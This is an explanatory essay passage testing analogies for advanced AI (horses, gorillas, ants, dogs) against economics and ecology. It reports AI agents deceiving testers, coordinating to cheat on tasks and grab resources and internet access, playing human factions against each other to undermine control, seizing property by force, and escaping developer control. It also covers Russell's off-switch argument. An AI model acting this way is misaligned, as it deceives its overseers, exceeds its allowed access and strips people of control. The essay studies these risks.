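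The comparison with horses is about work. The economist Wassily Leontief made it in 1966, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025), and again in 1983, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. According to the 2025 essay, a horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Trains replaced all but one of the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester within about three years. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

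The internal combustion engine ended this growth because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 about 3 million were left, a fall of nearly 90%.

The example of horses shows that machines may stop creating new work even after doing so for a long time. To conclude that people will lose their work, one must also assume that AI will replace them as completely as engines replaced horses, which has not happened so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, when Leontief's warning seemed to be coming true, and has mostly been far lower since.

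Unlike workers, horses also had owners who decided whether they bred. In 1940 only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, which suggests farmers mostly let old animals die without replacing them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so losing their jobs would not reduce their numbers in the same way.

### Gorillas did not design humans

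People train AI systems, test them and decide whether to keep them, which gorillas never did with the first humans. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. A less comforting commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that the gorillas' ancestors produced their superiors by chance, whereas people would be doing it on purpose.

An example from 2026 supports both sides. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Gorillas never had the option of rejecting humans in this way. But OpenAI presumably did not intend to train a deceptive model, and it could reject this one only because its tests revealed the problem.

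Russell presents the gorilla problem as avoidable and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a machine's owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts immediately, the average value is 2. If it first lets the owner, who knows the action's value, decide whether to switch the machine off, the owner will do so only when the action is harmful, and the average rises to 6.

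A machine that is uncertain about what its owner wants has a reason not to disable its off switch. The reason disappears if the machine becomes certain, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. Nobody has yet shown how to give a highly capable AI system the right kind of uncertainty and make it last. But the proposal does identify a choice that gorillas never had, since they did not design humans.

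### AI systems need not be on the same side

AI systems have different makers and owners, and people will use some of them against others. Calling AI a "second species" can hide this by suggesting that all AI would be on the same side.

But rival species don't usually act together either. The northern mammals that entered South America did not cooperate to displace the native species, and the cats among them ate the deer. Moravec also expected robot companies to compete with each other, and in his account this competition makes land and energy too expensive for people. Divisions among AI systems protect people only if some systems work for people and are strong enough to restrain the rest.

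People are divided too. Paul Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals", according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government tried to shut the system down, people might not know whether the danger came from the AI, a technology company or the government itself. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 with far more local allies than Spaniards, because many neighbouring peoples had reasons to fight the Aztecs.

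AI agents can also work together without anyone intending it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of agents that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Most of what they describe involved one company, OpenAI, so it is weak evidence on whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

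### Trade with more capable machines

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is because people can't communicate with ants, even though ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. Grace guesses that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, paid in sugar, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. But people can't tell ants what to do or promise them payment. AI and people can communicate, so this obstacle would not arise between them.

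Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can translate 100 pages or design 10 gardens, while a person can translate 2 pages or design one garden. In the time each takes to design a garden, the AI could translate 10 pages and the person only 2. If the person designs a garden for the AI in exchange for 5 translated pages, the person gets 5 pages instead of 2. The AI uses the six minutes it saved to translate 10 pages, and keeps 5 of them. Economists call this comparative advantage: each side gains by doing the work at which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest.

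However, an hour of the person's work saves the AI only six minutes, so nobody will pay more for that hour than six minutes of AI time costs. If AI time costs $200 an hour, the person can earn at most $20 an hour, and if the price falls to $2, at most 20 cents.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, defended his view that AI would not make human labour worthless against readers who had pointed out that horses must have had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this advantage did not keep horses in work. If a horse can plough one acre or move 5 tons of goods one mile in a day, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 tons the same distance, the horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. When the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to move another 10 tons. But if the farmer earns 10 cents for each of those tons and the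 horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer loses 50 cents a day.

Economists have argued that comparative advantage will leave most workers with useful tasks. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that someone could have written the same about horses a century ago, shortly before "the horse was not worth its feed and care".

AI might also make goods so cheap that people could live on very low wages. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they still needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Those costs probably fell much less. Housing might be a similar cost for people if AI companies wanted the same land.

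Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) is more optimistic. It doubts that demand for human labour will fall to zero, because people spend what they save through automation on other things. As manufactured goods became cheaper, Americans spent more on services such as health care and restaurants, which employ many people. Even if AI did all the work in 85% of the economy, and human work made up only 30% of the value of the rest, workers would still receive 4.5% of all income.

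Zero is too strict a test, since even horses did not lose their place by that standard. Farms still had 3 million of them in 1960. Workers in the United States now receive about 60% of national income. If their share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to become more than 13 times as large to keep total wages the same. The share might also fall further. Economic Forces reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects a growing variety of AI products to draw spending away from human services, as Diet Coke, energy drinks and other newcomers cut original Coke's share of the soda market from half to under a fifth.

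The possibility of trade does not protect people from force either. Grace argues that stealing from ants would gain people almost nothing, because what ants could offer is their labour. But people also have land, power stations and computers. Suppose AI systems gain 10 a year by trading with people, and could instead seize property worth 50 a year at a cost of 20. Seizing it would leave them with 30, which is more than they gain from trade. If people could raise the cost of seizure above 40, trade would be the better choice. European colonists in North America bought furs from Native peoples for more than two centuries, but they and their descendants still took most of the land.

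Grace notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, and that with ants, "go over there and we won't kill you" would achieve a lot. The ants would be better off moving than dying, but the bargain is similar to that of a mugger who takes a wallet and leaves. Grace also concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

### Machines do not eat, but they use land

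Scientific American raises the hope that people and machines could avoid competing, because machines need neither oxygen nor food. Machines might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. Bacteria similarly survived the arrival of animals, and some now live in animals' guts.

Horses did not compete with tractors for food either. A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for its feed. Olmstead and Rhode found that the United States used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960. Farmers switched most of the land to crops for people because tractors had replaced the animals that ate the feed.

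AI companies could similarly outbid farmers for land without wanting any wheat. If an acre earned $300 a year under wheat and $1,000 under solar panels that powered a data centre, its owner would have good reason to switch. Landowners would become richer, while everyone else might pay more for bread. As in the competition equations, a rival that needs only some of the same resources as a species can still displace it if the rival becomes numerous enough. Mining the outer planets would prevent this only if it were cheaper than using the Earth, or if people could stop machines from using more of the Earth.

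### What an analogy can establish

The example of gorillas is enough to show that a strong species can fall under the power of a weaker but cleverer one. Estimating how likely this is requires many cases that resemble AI in the respects that affect the outcome, chosen without regard to how they ended. Moravec's "almost never" is a claim about a base rate, the share of similar cases that end in a certain way, but ecologists have found few clear cases in which competition alone caused an extinction.

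Even with an agreed set of cases, the estimated risk depends on whether losing means extinction or loss of control. Humans are far more intelligent than any other mammal, yet only about 1% to 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500, which suggests a low risk of extinction for the less intelligent species. But hardly any wild mammal could stop people from destroying its habitat, which suggests that loss of control is almost certain.

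The choice of comparison can settle the answer before anyone looks at the evidence:

| People and AI are like | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsupials and their superior rivals | It spreads independently and takes what people need | People die out |
| Gorillas and humans | It is more intelligent and has its own aims | People survive if AI allows it |
| Horses and tractors | It does people's work more cheaply | People lose their work |
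| Breeders and dogs | People choose which systems reproduce | People stay in charge |
| Mitochondria and their host cells | It merges with people and coordinates the whole | People survive but cannot leave |
| Carpenters and hammers | It does nothing unless someone uses it | People stay in charge |

The comparison with dogs shows the problem most clearly because either side can be cast as the dogs. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to dogs and people to their breeders, while Butler expected people to become the dogs. Which of them is right depends on whether people will control the reproduction of machines or machines will control the reproduction of people, and the comparison was supposed to help answer that question.

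Thinking of AI as a friend can mislead as badly as thinking of it as a threat. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, talking to and petting them, until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects people to be more tempted to make this mistake with AI, because developers train it to seem human. But he also thinks the choice between "tool" and "competitor" is too narrow, since some AI systems may be fellow creatures whose interests deserve moral concern.

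Ngo uses a comparison from Russell to argue for preparing for advanced AI without predicting how it will turn out. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people might doubt that it was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they should still put a lot of effort into preparing. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to any risk, however small. He thinks that if the probability of an AI catastrophe were far below 1%, researchers would probably need to clear up basic confusions in their arguments before doing anything else.

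AI can also move from one row of the table to another. A chatbot that only answers questions on its developer's computers is much like a hammer. If the developer lets it act on its own but can still retrain or withdraw it, it is more like a dog. Once copies of it run on computers that nobody can find, the developer no longer controls them as a breeder controls dogs, even though the model's weights may be the same.
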